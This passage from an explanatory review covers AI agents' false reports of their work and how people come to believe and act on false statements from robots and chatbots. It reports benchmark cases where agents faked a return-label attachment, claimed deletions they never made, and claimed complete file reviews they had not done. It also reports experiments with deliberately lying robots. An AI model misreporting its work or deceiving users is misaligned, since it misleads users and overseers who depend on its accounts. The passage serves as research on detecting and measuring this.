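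In one task, agents had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got the higher task-completion score. In another case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search allowance and deleted nothing from a mailbox, but told the user it had deleted every eligible thread.

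Zhang and colleagues did not count an agent as deceptive if it reported that it had failed or relied on a corrupted result that it had no reason to doubt, so their rates are better evidence of deception than a count of wrong answers. However, a single model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged all the reports, including its own.

### Reports of work that agents did not do

A user who asks an agent to review fifty files usually sees only its summary, not which files it opened. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built OverclaimBench to measure how often such summaries misrepresent the work. The benchmark has five tasks, each involving a set of files:

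1. turning a software team's backlog into a plan;
2. checking a collection of mathematical proofs;
3. auditing the security of a billing service;
4. reviewing the configuration of computer infrastructure;
5. deciding whether a payments service is ready for release.

The agents had working tools and no incentive to lie. All the files in a task would fit into the model's working memory at once, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room. The agent was also told to explain how it had scoped its review, so it had an obvious chance to mention anything it had left out.

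The researchers recorded every tool call and its result. For each file, they listed the lines that appeared in no other file, and counted the file as covered if any of those lines appeared in a result. This standard is lenient, because a search that returned one such line from a long file was enough. A program made this comparison without using a model. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the agent's final report alongside the list of covered and uncovered files, and decided whether the report was misleading.

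They tested 12 models, most of them 100 times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews and so contributed only 40 runs, for a total of 1,140. Each task also contained between one and four deliberate defects, so the researchers could see what the agents missed:

| Coverage and report | Runs | Share of runs | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
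| Left files out and said so | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files out and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files out but claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The agents left out at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9 per cent). In 622 of these (80.4 per cent), the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the omission. Those 622 runs were 54.6 per cent of the total.

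Only explicit false claims are overclaims in the strict sense, a distinction that greatly affects the results for some models. Grok-4.6 misled in 62 of its 82 incomplete reviews, but in 54 of those 62 it just did not mention the gap. The combined rate of false claims and omissions ranged from 59 per cent of incomplete reviews for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 per cent for GPT 5.6-Luna.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file. The false claim probably did not cause the misses, since agents that admitted leaving files out missed even more. Detection depended on whether the agent had read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2 per cent of defects when they had seen all the evidence and 1.8 per cent when they had not. But a false claim of completeness leaves the user with no reason to check the files the agent skipped.

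Some agents can hand parts of a job to other agents, called subagents. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited this for six of the models. Using subagents led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, 83 to 100 per cent of the reports did not disclose this, depending on the model.

OverclaimBench probably overstates how often agents skip files in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because agents did not reliably skip files in simpler sets. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. But the lenient standard made some agents look more thorough than they were. Of the runs that covered every file, 17.8 per cent read less than half of the lines.

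### What users complain about

Benchmarks show what agents do in tasks that researchers design. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied failures in ordinary use by collecting 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. They found 6,623 descriptions of an agent failing to do a job as the user expected, and sorted them into 23 categories.

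Agents misrepresented something in 17.3 per cent of these failures. In the largest group, 10.3 per cent of all failures, the agent reported actions it had not taken. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it said it had. In a further 3.2 per cent, the agent misrepresented the state of the system it was working in, and in 0.8 per cent it cited sources that did not support what it said.

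The remaining 3.1 per cent concerned the agent's own tools. For example, one agent said it could not send email even though it was connected to Gmail. These are false accounts of the agent's abilities rather than of the world, and excluding them lowers the share to about 14 per cent.

These figures are shares of complaints, not rates of failure. Mittal and colleagues say that Reddit posts cannot measure prevalence, and their survey of 73 experienced users supports this. The categories that came up most often on Reddit were not the ones the users had experienced most often. The users also expected the most serious failures, including false reports of actions, to be the hardest to notice. If they are right, people may never complain about many of the false reports they receive.

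Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, using a method that does not rely on users noticing false accounts. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6 per cent of the episodes of misalignment, according to Smyth and colleagues, who cite the study. This figure, too, does not show what share of all sessions contained an inaccurate report.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

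Averaging all these results would produce a meaningless number, as the scores of two models show. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6-Sol took part in three of the same benchmarks:

| Test | What the rate is a share of | Claude Opus 5 | GPT 5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | App tasks under pressure | 0% | 15.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Neutral tool-use tasks | 9.3% | 2.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Tool-use tasks with an inducement | 36.0% | 36.8% |
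| Xu and colleagues | Neutral long-horizon tasks | 58.3% | 1.5% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete file reviews | 59.0% | 94.9% |

Claude Opus 5 looks more honest in the first and last rows, while GPT 5.6-Sol looks far more honest in the long-horizon tasks. Neither model has a single rate of deception for all these tests to estimate. The benchmarks also use different judges and different rules for omissions, and each model ran inside different software.

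Even within one study, the average depends on the mix of cases. Sethi and colleagues used six kinds of silent failure and two kinds that came with an error, and the average across all eight was 14.1 per cent. Counting only the silent failures would give 18.8 per cent, and counting only the failures that came with an error would give zero.

The rates are also a poor guide to how often a user will get a false account, because most of the benchmarks start after something has gone wrong. Suppose a tool fails silently in one lookup out of 100, and the agent responds dishonestly to 18.8 per cent of those failures. The user would then get a dishonest answer in about one lookup out of 530. Doing this calculation for a real product requires knowing how often its tools fail, which will differ from one office or home to the next.

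### What the rates leave open about intent

Most of these studies measure false accounts without investigating why the system gave them. Guo and colleagues call an agent deceptive if its report makes a task look more successful than it was. Zhang and colleagues also judge what the agent told the user, not what it intended.

The evidence rules out simple ignorance in many cases. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the agent's log recorded "Dose found: None" for Xarelto, a blood thinner, but the agent still gave the user a specific dose. In OverclaimBench, the agent claimed to have read all the files even though its context included a record of which ones it had opened. Both agents had information that contradicted what they told the user, unlike a chatbot that repeats an outdated deadline because it found nothing better.

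An agent may have the information without using it to mislead. At the end of a long review, it might confuse what it planned to read with what it read, much as a robot might report the command it sent to its arm rather than what the arm did. It might also have learned to write reports that sound complete because training rewarded them. Smyth and colleagues favour explanations based on training, but they did not test them.

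The best evidence that false accounts serve a goal still comes from DECEPEVAL, where inducements raised deception by an average of 41.6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a version of each task without pressure, which makes a similar comparison possible, but their headline rates cover only the versions with pressure. OverclaimBench has no such comparison, so its very high rates are strong evidence that agents' reports are unreliable but much weaker evidence that the agents are trying to deceive anyone.

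### The missing figures for robots

None of these benchmarks tested a physical robot. The sixteen experiments that Esposito and colleagues reviewed do not show how often robots give users a false account, because researchers planned the falsehoods in them.

Applying the software rates to a kitchen robot would be risky. A coding agent's transcript records exactly what each tool returned, but a robot's log may show that its arm finished turning even though the knob never moved. The robot could then give a false account that matches its log, and the method behind OverclaimBench would not detect it.

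A comparable test would need an independent check on the stove. Researchers could make the gripper slip on half of the attempts and compare the robot's account with the knob's position. They could also vary whether the controller reports the slip or only that the movement is complete. If the robot behaved like the model that Sethi and colleagues tested, it would admit the failure when the controller reported the slip, but would often claim success when the controller reported only that the movement was complete.

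## Do people come to believe false information from a robot?

People often come to believe false information from a robot, but experiments have had mixed results on whether a robot is as convincing as a person. Researchers have looked for changes in what people remember seeing, how they answer questions on a subject they have studied, and what political opinions they hold.

Someone who repeats a robot's false statement may not believe it. They might be agreeing out of politeness, or guessing that the robot knows better. Memory experiments reduce the influence of politeness by testing people alone after the conversation.

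### False memories from a robot partner

Suppose a robot and its owner are trying to recall what was on the kitchen counter. The robot lists the kettle, the bread and a toaster, but there was no toaster. If the owner later remembers seeing one, psychologists call this *social contagion of memory*. They have a standard way of producing it:

1. A participant studies some material, such as pictures of household scenes, together with a partner who secretly works for the experimenters.
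2. The two recall what they saw. The partner is mostly right but occasionally names something that was not there.
3. After a short delay, the participant takes a memory test alone.
4. The researchers compare how often participants report the planted items with how often people report them when nobody has suggested them.

*Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* (2023) describes two experiments, with 120 people in total, in which a social robot misreported which words participants had studied. The words were emotionally neutral. When participants were later asked to recognise the words they had studied, they falsely remembered 77 per cent of those the robot had misreported. The robot influenced people as strongly as human partners did.

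People falsely recognise some words that nobody has suggested, so the robot accounts for only the difference between that rate and the 77 per cent.

### Why the warnings failed

The robot also told people that it had doubts about what it was saying. A single warning did not reduce the false memories. More frequent warnings about particular words made participants more cautious overall but did not stop them from remembering those words.

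A likely reason is that a warning helps only if people remember what it applied to. To reject "toaster" on the test, a participant has to recall that the word came from the robot and that the robot was unsure of it. If they have forgotten both, the word seems familiar, and they can easily mistake this familiarity for having seen it. Even if they are more cautious, they still can't tell which of the familiar words to doubt.

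Experiments with human partners support this explanation. In *Explorations in the social contagion of memory*, false memories persisted when experimenters explicitly warned participants about their partner's errors, and when the test let participants attribute an item to the partner. If participants had only been deferring to the partner, these changes should have reduced the false memories.

People also lose track of what came from a machine. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote about them, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, they were worse at identifying the source of an idea or text if they had used the chatbot, especially if it had helped with only one of the two steps. A warning about the chatbot's reliability would be little use to someone who no longer knew which ideas came from it, though the chatbot in this study was not set up to give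 false information.

Warnings have weakened contagion in some other experiments with human partners. But if a medication robot says "You took your pill at eight, though I'm not certain," a man might remember taking the pill but forget that the robot was unsure. *Unavoidable Social Contagion* recommends that conversational agents avoid giving uncertain information or, failing that, warn people frequently.

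### Witnesses and their interviewers

An earlier experiment found that people resisted a robot's false suggestions. In *Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers* (2013), Bethel, Eakin and colleagues showed 101 people a slideshow of a crime, in which a man stole money and a calculator while pretending to fix a chair. Either a person or NAO, a small humanoid robot, then interviewed each witness. Some interviews included questions about objects that had not been in the slides.

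*Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* (Mississippi State University, 2013) compared a human interviewer with a robot controlled by a hidden operator. Both used the same script. The human's misleading questions reduced the accuracy of witnesses' recall by 40 per cent, while the robot's had no significant effect.

This result is weaker than the study's title suggests. Each comparison involved only about 48 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect from the robot. The effect was statistically significant for the human and not for the robot, but that doesn't establish that the two differed. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a p-value of about 0.09 for that difference, assuming both interviewers affected memory in the same direction.

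If the difference is real, the robot's manner may explain it. Buchanan (2017), in *Reducing social demands in child eyewitness memory using robot interviewers*, analysed interviews from a similar study, in which a human interviewer's misleading information impaired children's memory but a robot's did not. The human asked more questions and gave more affirmation and nonverbal encouragement than the robot, so the children may have felt less pressure to agree with the robot.

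A more responsive machine might therefore mislead people more. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this with chatbots instead of a robot in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups. One group had no interview. The other three answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One of these groups used a written form, one used a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and one used a chatbot with a language model that responded to each answer.

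One question was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", but they had arrived on foot. If a participant said there was a camera, the language-model chatbot confirmed this and added that the camera had probably filmed the car. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to agree with people's answers.

| Interview | False memories soon afterwards | False memories a week later |
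|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five misleading details. The scripted chatbot and the written form did not differ significantly in the first test, so putting the questions in a chat window made little difference by itself. The chatbot that confirmed and embellished wrong answers produced significantly more false memories than either of these.

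A robot's appearance may matter less than its responses. *Do not fear your robot overlords* reports two experiments at Wellington in which people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement containing misleading information. The statement supposedly came from a robot that looked human, mechanical or like a mixture of the two. The researchers expected people to distrust the almost-human robot and believe it less, but the robot's appearance did not affect how much the statement misled them, even when the researchers drew attention to how much people trusted the source. Because participants only read the statement, the experiments do not show whether appearance matters when people talk with a robot.

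### A robot that argued about electric circuits

González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025), in *Sense and Sensibility*, tested whether a robot could argue students out of correct answers on a subject they had studied, rather than alter their memory of something they saw once. At a Swedish school, 40 students individually met Furhat, a tabletop robot with an animated face.

The students judged whether eight statements about electric circuits were true or false. For each statement, a student chose an answer on a screen, and the robot said whether it agreed and gave four arguments for its own answer. The student then gave a final answer, without finding out who was right. The robot argued for the correct answer on six statements and the wrong answer on two.

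Students initially disagreed with the robot 139 times and changed their answer to match the robot's in 117 of those cases. They gave way in 34 of 45 disagreements when the robot was wrong and 83 of 94 when it was right, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reported counts also show how the students' accuracy changed:

| Questions | Correct before the robot's arguments | Correct afterwards |
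|---|---|---|
| Six on which the robot was right | 146 of 240 (61%) | 229 of 240 (95%) |
| Two on which the robot was wrong | 45 of 80 (56%) | 11 of 80 (14%) |
| All eight | 191 of 320 (60%) | 240 of 320 (75%) |

The students did better overall because the robot was right more often than they were. They finished with 75 per cent correct, the same score as the robot. An owner whose home robot is usually right might likewise be better informed on average but still be wrong about the stove when it matters.

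The robot was wrong on two questions. Thirty students ended up with the wrong answer to both, and nine more got one of them wrong. The robot did not cause all of these errors, because 35 of the 69 wrong answers were the students' own first choices. The researchers had picked these two questions because they were easy, but a score of 56 per cent is not much better than guessing on a true-or-false question. The robot may often have swayed students who were unsure, rather than changed their firm beliefs.

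The students' own reports also leave some doubt about how much they believed the robot. They said it had convinced them in about 84 per cent of disagreements, but their average rating of how far it had changed their minds was only 3.43 out of 5. Some may simply have chosen the answer that seemed safer.

On four of the questions the robot answered correctly, its wording, voice and expression made it seem certain, neutral or uncertain, depending on the student's group. Students followed it in 94.4 per cent of cases when it seemed certain and 71.4 per cent when it seemed uncertain. It always seemed neutral when it was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether students would have followed its wrong answers less often if it had seemed uncertain.

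### Does experience with AI help?

Students who had used language models more than average were more likely to side with the robot. On the two questions where the robot was wrong, they scored 71 per cent higher on the study's measure of siding with it (p = 0.038). González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that using AI makes people see it as more reliable.

This finding needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. The researchers compared students on many questionnaire items, so one or two differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Heavier users might also differ in other ways, such as being less confident about physics. The robot did not run on a language model, because the researchers needed to control what it said.

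Other evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues found that people less familiar with chatbots but more familiar with AI technology were more susceptible to false memories. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* cites research by Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington suggesting that people who know more about how AI models work are harder to persuade. Her finding needn't contradict the Swedish one, because a student can use a chatbot every day without learning why it makes mistakes.

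### False explanations

The robot in the Swedish school gave reasons for every answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reasons contributed. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this with written explanations in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Each of 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then revise the rating. Half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

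A wrong verdict with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. So a home robot that said "The stove is off because I turned the knob at nine" would probably be more convincing than one that said only "The stove is off", even if both statements were false.

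Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler reason may be that someone who already doubts a false headline has more to revise when the AI system calls it true than when the system calls it false.

When an explanation did not logically support the verdict, it was less effective, and people believed false headlines 0.35 points less. A robot that said "The stove is off because I cleaned it yesterday" should therefore be less convincing. But people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected.

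*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were more likely to believe false headlines that came with deceptive explanations. That version also tested trivia, and at least one item was mislabeled. It listed "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treated an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although black boxes are in fact bright orange. The results for headlines do not depend on that item.

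### More facts and more falsehoods

A chatbot can also give many reasons during a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about political issues. The models tried to persuade participants to adopt a position, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

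The researchers gave the models different instructions, such as to tell stories or to appeal to people's moral values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 points compared with a control group, while a simple instruction to be persuasive moved it by 8.3. Across the eight kinds of instruction, each additional factual claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight kinds of instruction, its margin of error ranged from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one.

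The same instruction made the models less accurate. When told to use information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. Claims per conversation would rise from an average of 5.6 to 22.1, and the share that were inaccurate from 16 to 29.7 per cent. A person would hear between six and seven inaccurate claims in a conversation instead of about one.

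The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News. He said that a model that needs a great many facts will eventually run out of good ones.

The study measured people's opinions, not whether they believed each false claim. Someone might come to support a policy after hearing 20 claims, even if they forgot most of them and never believed the false ones. The study is therefore good evidence that persuasive chatbots expose people to more falsehoods, but only indirect evidence of how many of them people believe.

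### What a body adds

These experiments make different comparisons, and several have nothing to do with a body:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* | Robot and human partners | Similar influence on memory |
| Bethel and colleagues | Robot and human interviewers | Only the human had a significant effect |
| *Do not fear your robot overlords* | Robots of different appearance | No difference |
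| Chan and colleagues | Chatbots and a written form | Most false memories with the responsive chatbot |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Chatbot and a written message | Conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive |
| Danry and colleagues | Verdicts with and without explanations | Explanations more convincing |
| González-Oliveras and colleagues | No person, screen or text for comparison | Students usually followed the robot |

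The two studies that directly compared a robot with a person had conflicting results, but they used different tasks. In one, the robot reported what it supposedly remembered, and in the other it included false details in its questions. Bilge Mutlu, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, suggested after the second experiment that people don't pick up on robots' cues as they do on other people's because they are unfamiliar with robots. If he is right, people may have become easier for robots to mislead since 2013, as they have become used to talking to machines.

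Why people agree with a robot may also matter. Discover's *Children Give in to Robot Peer Pressure* describes an experiment in which robots deliberately gave wrong answers. Of the children's wrong answers, 74 per cent matched the robots'. Sixty adults gave in to pressure from other people but not from robots. Adults may feel little need to fit in with a robot but still trust it when they are unsure of the facts, as the students in Sweden seem to have been.

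Conversation has a clearer effect on false beliefs than a robot's body does. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot that had no body, and the summary or chatbot was either honest or misleading. The misleading summary increased false memories, but the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more.

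Some indirect evidence suggests that a robot's physical presence affects whether people believe false information from it. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of research on robots that adapt to their users, cites an experiment in which students learned more from a physically present robot tutor than from a voice or a virtual tutor, but the robot was teaching them correct information. In *Explorations in the social contagion of memory*, people were more likely to adopt errors from a physically present partner than from a simulated one, though the physically present partner was human.

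A body could even make a machine less persuasive if the machine has to speak, because speech delivers fewer claims than text in the same time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI systems lost their advantage over skilled human persuaders when researchers limited how much the systems could write.

None of these experiments isolated the effect of a robot's body on whether people believe it. To do that, researchers would need to compare whether people believe the same false statement from a robot in the room, the same robot on a screen, and a loudspeaker with the same voice.

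### How long the beliefs last

Danry and colleagues measured belief immediately after people saw the AI system's verdict. The students in Sweden had no follow-up test, so nobody knows whether they still had the wrong idea about circuits the next day.

Chan and colleagues tested people again after a week. False memories from the language-model chatbot had not faded, but people who had not been interviewed made more mistakes than before. The difference between the two groups therefore shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points.

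The longest follow-up was a month, after which Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained. Science News reports that in a related study of more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, the effect of a short conversation with a chatbot was weaker but still detectable a month later.

These follow-ups measured what remained after one short encounter, but someone who lives with a robot may hear from it every day. People become more likely to form a false memory as another person repeats an error, and a robot with a faulty sensor could repeat the same error every evening. Trust may also grow. *Responsible Personalisation* cites a longer study by van Maris and colleagues in which people tended to trust a robot more in later sessions.

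Living with a robot also gives people more chances to catch its mistakes. In the circuits study, students who resisted the robot at their first disagreement gave way in 58 per cent of later disagreements, compared with 94 per cent for those who gave way the first time. Resisting once may have made the first group more confident, or they may have been more sceptical from the start.

The robot in that study was wrong on a quarter of the questions. A home robot that was wrong once a month would give its owner much less reason to doubt it. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what the owner would believe when such a robot made one of its rare mistakes.

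## Do people act on false information, and what happens when they find out?

A false belief that the stove is off does little harm until someone acts on it, for example by going to bed. *Reliance* means acting on a system's statement without checking it. This is often sensible, as when someone trusts a thermometer to decide whether to wear a coat. Reliance becomes *overreliance* when checking would have been better.

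### When is it worth checking?

Suppose that walking to the kitchen costs the owner 1 point of inconvenience, and going to bed with a burner on costs her 50. If the robot's reports are right with probability p, going straight to bed costs her 50(1 − p) points on average, while checking always costs 1. Checking is the better choice when

50(1 − p) > 1

which means when the robot is right less than 98 per cent of the time. More generally, if a check costs c and acting on a falsehood costs L, she should check unless the robot is right more often than

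1 − c/L

If she expects a lit burner to cause a fire that would lose her 5,000 points, she can reasonably rely on the robot only if it is right more than 99.98 per cent of the time. If the loss from a lit burner is the original 50 points, but she has a broken leg and would lose 10 points by walking, she can reasonably rely on a robot that is right a little over 80 per cent of the time.

She also has to know how often the robot is right, which she can learn only from the reports she checks. Even if every report is correct, she has to check 149 of them before she can conclude, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that the robot is right more than 98 per cent of the time. If she walks to the kitchen to check one report each evening, this takes nearly five months.

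### Why a good record can mislead

This calculation works well for a worn sensor, whose errors are roughly random, but badly for deception, because deceptive statements cluster where they serve a purpose.

Suppose the robot has made 1,000 evening reports and 10 were false. Its manufacturer has tuned it to cut the stove check short when other jobs are waiting. That happened on 40 evenings, and all 10 false reports came on those evenings. The robot is right 99 per cent of the time overall, which seems to justify the owner in going to bed without checking the stove herself. On busy evenings, however, it is right only 75 per cent of the time, and she loses an average of 12.5 points by not checking.

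Over the 1,000 evenings, she loses 500 points if she never checks and 1,000 if she always checks. She would lose only 40 if she checked just on the 40 busy evenings, but she can't do that unless she knows what purpose the false reports serve.

A record of accurate reports can mislead people even more when the subject changes. If a robot has correctly reported the weather 300 times, its owner still has little evidence about whether it would report a fault that could force its maker to issue a recall.

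### Assistants that are always wrong

People seldom do this arithmetic, but they might still learn from experience whom to believe. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text-based AI assistants. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant and could change their answers.

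The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. On the first four questions it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others did not. The table gives the share who adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question:

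| Fifth question | Assistant's record | Participants told the correct answers | Participants not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| One they were unsure about | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| One they were unsure about | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| One they were confidently right about | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| One they were confidently right about | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

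Without feedback, people who had just heard four wrong answers in a row followed the assistant about as readily as people who had heard four right ones, with no significant difference between them. With feedback they became more careful, but on questions they were unsure about, 61 per cent still took the advice of an assistant that had been wrong every time. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched answers by chance.

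When the assistant with a perfect record argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question, it persuaded unsure participants 96 per cent of the time. Only 24 people were in this position, but this result is the most relevant to deception because the owner of a usually truthful robot could face the same situation.

The assistants could convince people without a good record. In a further experiment with paid adult volunteers, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with it, and human advisers persuaded 50 per cent. Trust in the AI system seems to start high and fall only when people see it make mistakes.

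The instructions barred participants from looking anything up, so these experiments show what people do when they can't check. Following the assistant was fairly reasonable at first, because students working alone scored only 49 per cent on the questions, about the same as guessing, but it was much less reasonable after four errors. Participants also lost nothing by being wrong, and people might take more care when a mistake could do harm, as with a stove.

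### A robot that disagrees about a pill

Someone whose memory contradicts the robot has a reason to check. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video of a family healthcare robot, filmed from the user's point of view. The robot says it is four o'clock and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers the time as five o'clock. Participants then said what they would do in the user's place.

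Of the 166 who chose one of the two times, 68 per cent followed the robot. Their choice depended heavily on how they explained the disagreement:

| Most likely explanation | People who gave it | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 63 | 87% |
| The clocks had changed | 16 | 63% |
| The robot was at fault | 35 | 46% |
| Someone else had changed the robot's information | 35 | 34% |

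In half of the videos, the robot explained where its information came from, mentioning an iPad and a shared family account. The explanation reduced the share of people who blamed the user from 50 to 22 per cent and raised the share who thought someone else had changed the schedule from 5 to 35 per cent. It had less effect on what people decided. Among those who chose one of the two times, 63 per cent followed the robot that gave the explanation and 73 per cent followed the one that did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

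Wang and colleagues conclude that people tend to trust such robots too much. But the scenario does not show who was right, and a stored schedule may well be more reliable than someone's memory. The 16 people who thought the robot was at fault and still followed it are better evidence of overreliance, though even they may have thought that an hour made little difference. The questionnaire did not list checking the prescription as an option, which would have taken little effort and settled the matter.

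### Following a robot through smoke

An older experiment suggested that people would follow an unreliable robot even when their safety seemed to be at stake. Georgia Tech's 2016 news release *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. Researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in by.

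All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot during the emergency, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. In small additional trials, the robot made obvious errors during the emergency. People then began to question it, but some still followed its directions towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

The volunteers may not have believed they were in danger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered, including that volunteers followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought doing so was part of the experiment. The robot in the main experiment also pointed to a real exit, so those who followed it were not acting on false information. The experiment is better evidence that people under pressure overlook a robot's earlier mistakes than that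 they would follow a deceptive robot into danger.

### A false warning about police

The roboticists Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard (2023) had a robotic assistant lie to people and then let them find out. They recruited 341 people online and 20 in person to drive a simulated car. Each driver was rushing a friend to hospital and read that the friend would die if the journey took too long. As the drive began, the assistant reported that its sensors had detected police ahead, though there were none. It advised the driver to stay under the 20 mph speed limit because speeding would make the journey much longer.

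The warning influenced many of the drivers. Nine of the 20 people in the laboratory (45 per cent) and 31 per cent of those online kept to the limit, compared with 11 per cent of a group with no robotic assistant. The odds of an online driver obeying the limit were about 3.6 times as high with the false warning. Drivers in the laboratory often explained that they thought the robot knew more about the situation than they did.

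In their review, Esposito and colleagues reverse the comparison, writing that only 11 per cent of drivers without the robot broke the limit. That must be a slip, because it would mean the warning made people drive faster. The gap between the laboratory and online figures probably means little, because 20 people are too few to measure a difference of that size.

At the end of the drive, participants learned that there had been no police and asked the robot why it had given them false information. It gave one of five replies:

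- It said only that they had arrived, with no apology.
- It said "I am sorry", without mentioning deception.
- It apologised for deceiving them.
- It apologised for deceiving them in emotional terms and asked for forgiveness.
- It apologised and explained that it had expected them to drive recklessly in their emotional state, and had decided that deceiving them was the best way to slow them down.

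Trust fell whichever reply people received, but among the online drivers it fell least after the bare "I am sorry". The review's text reverses this result too, saying that the bare apology left trust lower than the other replies did. But its table describes a difference in how much trust *changed*, which fits the experimenters' account that this apology worked best. Among the three replies that admitted deception, the explanation worked best.

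Rogers and his colleagues were worried by the success of the apology that did not mention the deception. People tend to assume that a false statement from a machine is a malfunction, and this apology does not correct them. The driver would then forgive the system for a sensor fault that never happened.

### Finding a falsehood without finding the deception

Esposito and colleagues describe a study in which 73 students played rock-paper-scissors against a robot that sometimes cheated. When the robot changed its hand after seeing theirs, the students usually thought it was cheating on purpose to win. When it kept the same hand but announced the wrong result, they more often took this for a mistake or a flaw in its programming. People therefore seem more likely to excuse a robot's cheating as a fault when it says something false than when they can see the trick.

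People were similarly unsure about the AI assistants that were always wrong. Jones and colleagues asked people in the feedback experiment to rate, on a seven-point scale, how likely it was that the assistant had made honest errors and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The average ratings were 5.7 and 5.9, respectively. The assistant had been instructed to mislead them, and although they noticed that it was unreliable, they couldn't tell why.

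An owner who wrongly blames a dirty camera may even trust the robot more once she has cleaned it.

### How much trust people lose

The sixteen experiments that Esposito and colleagues reviewed involved 2,663 people, but one experiment supplied 1,565 of them and the smallest had 14. The reviewers did not combine the results in a meta-analysis, because the experiments measured too many different things. They found that deception tends to reduce trust, with some exceptions that depend on the setting.

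Two of the experiments show the usual pattern. In one, 37 people played a memory card game while a robot gave advice. Those who received wrong suggestions rated the robot less reliable, had less faith in its abilities and were less willing to take further suggestions. This is a sensible response to bad advice, whether or not anyone intended it to mislead, so the experiment shows the effects of error more clearly than the effects of deception.

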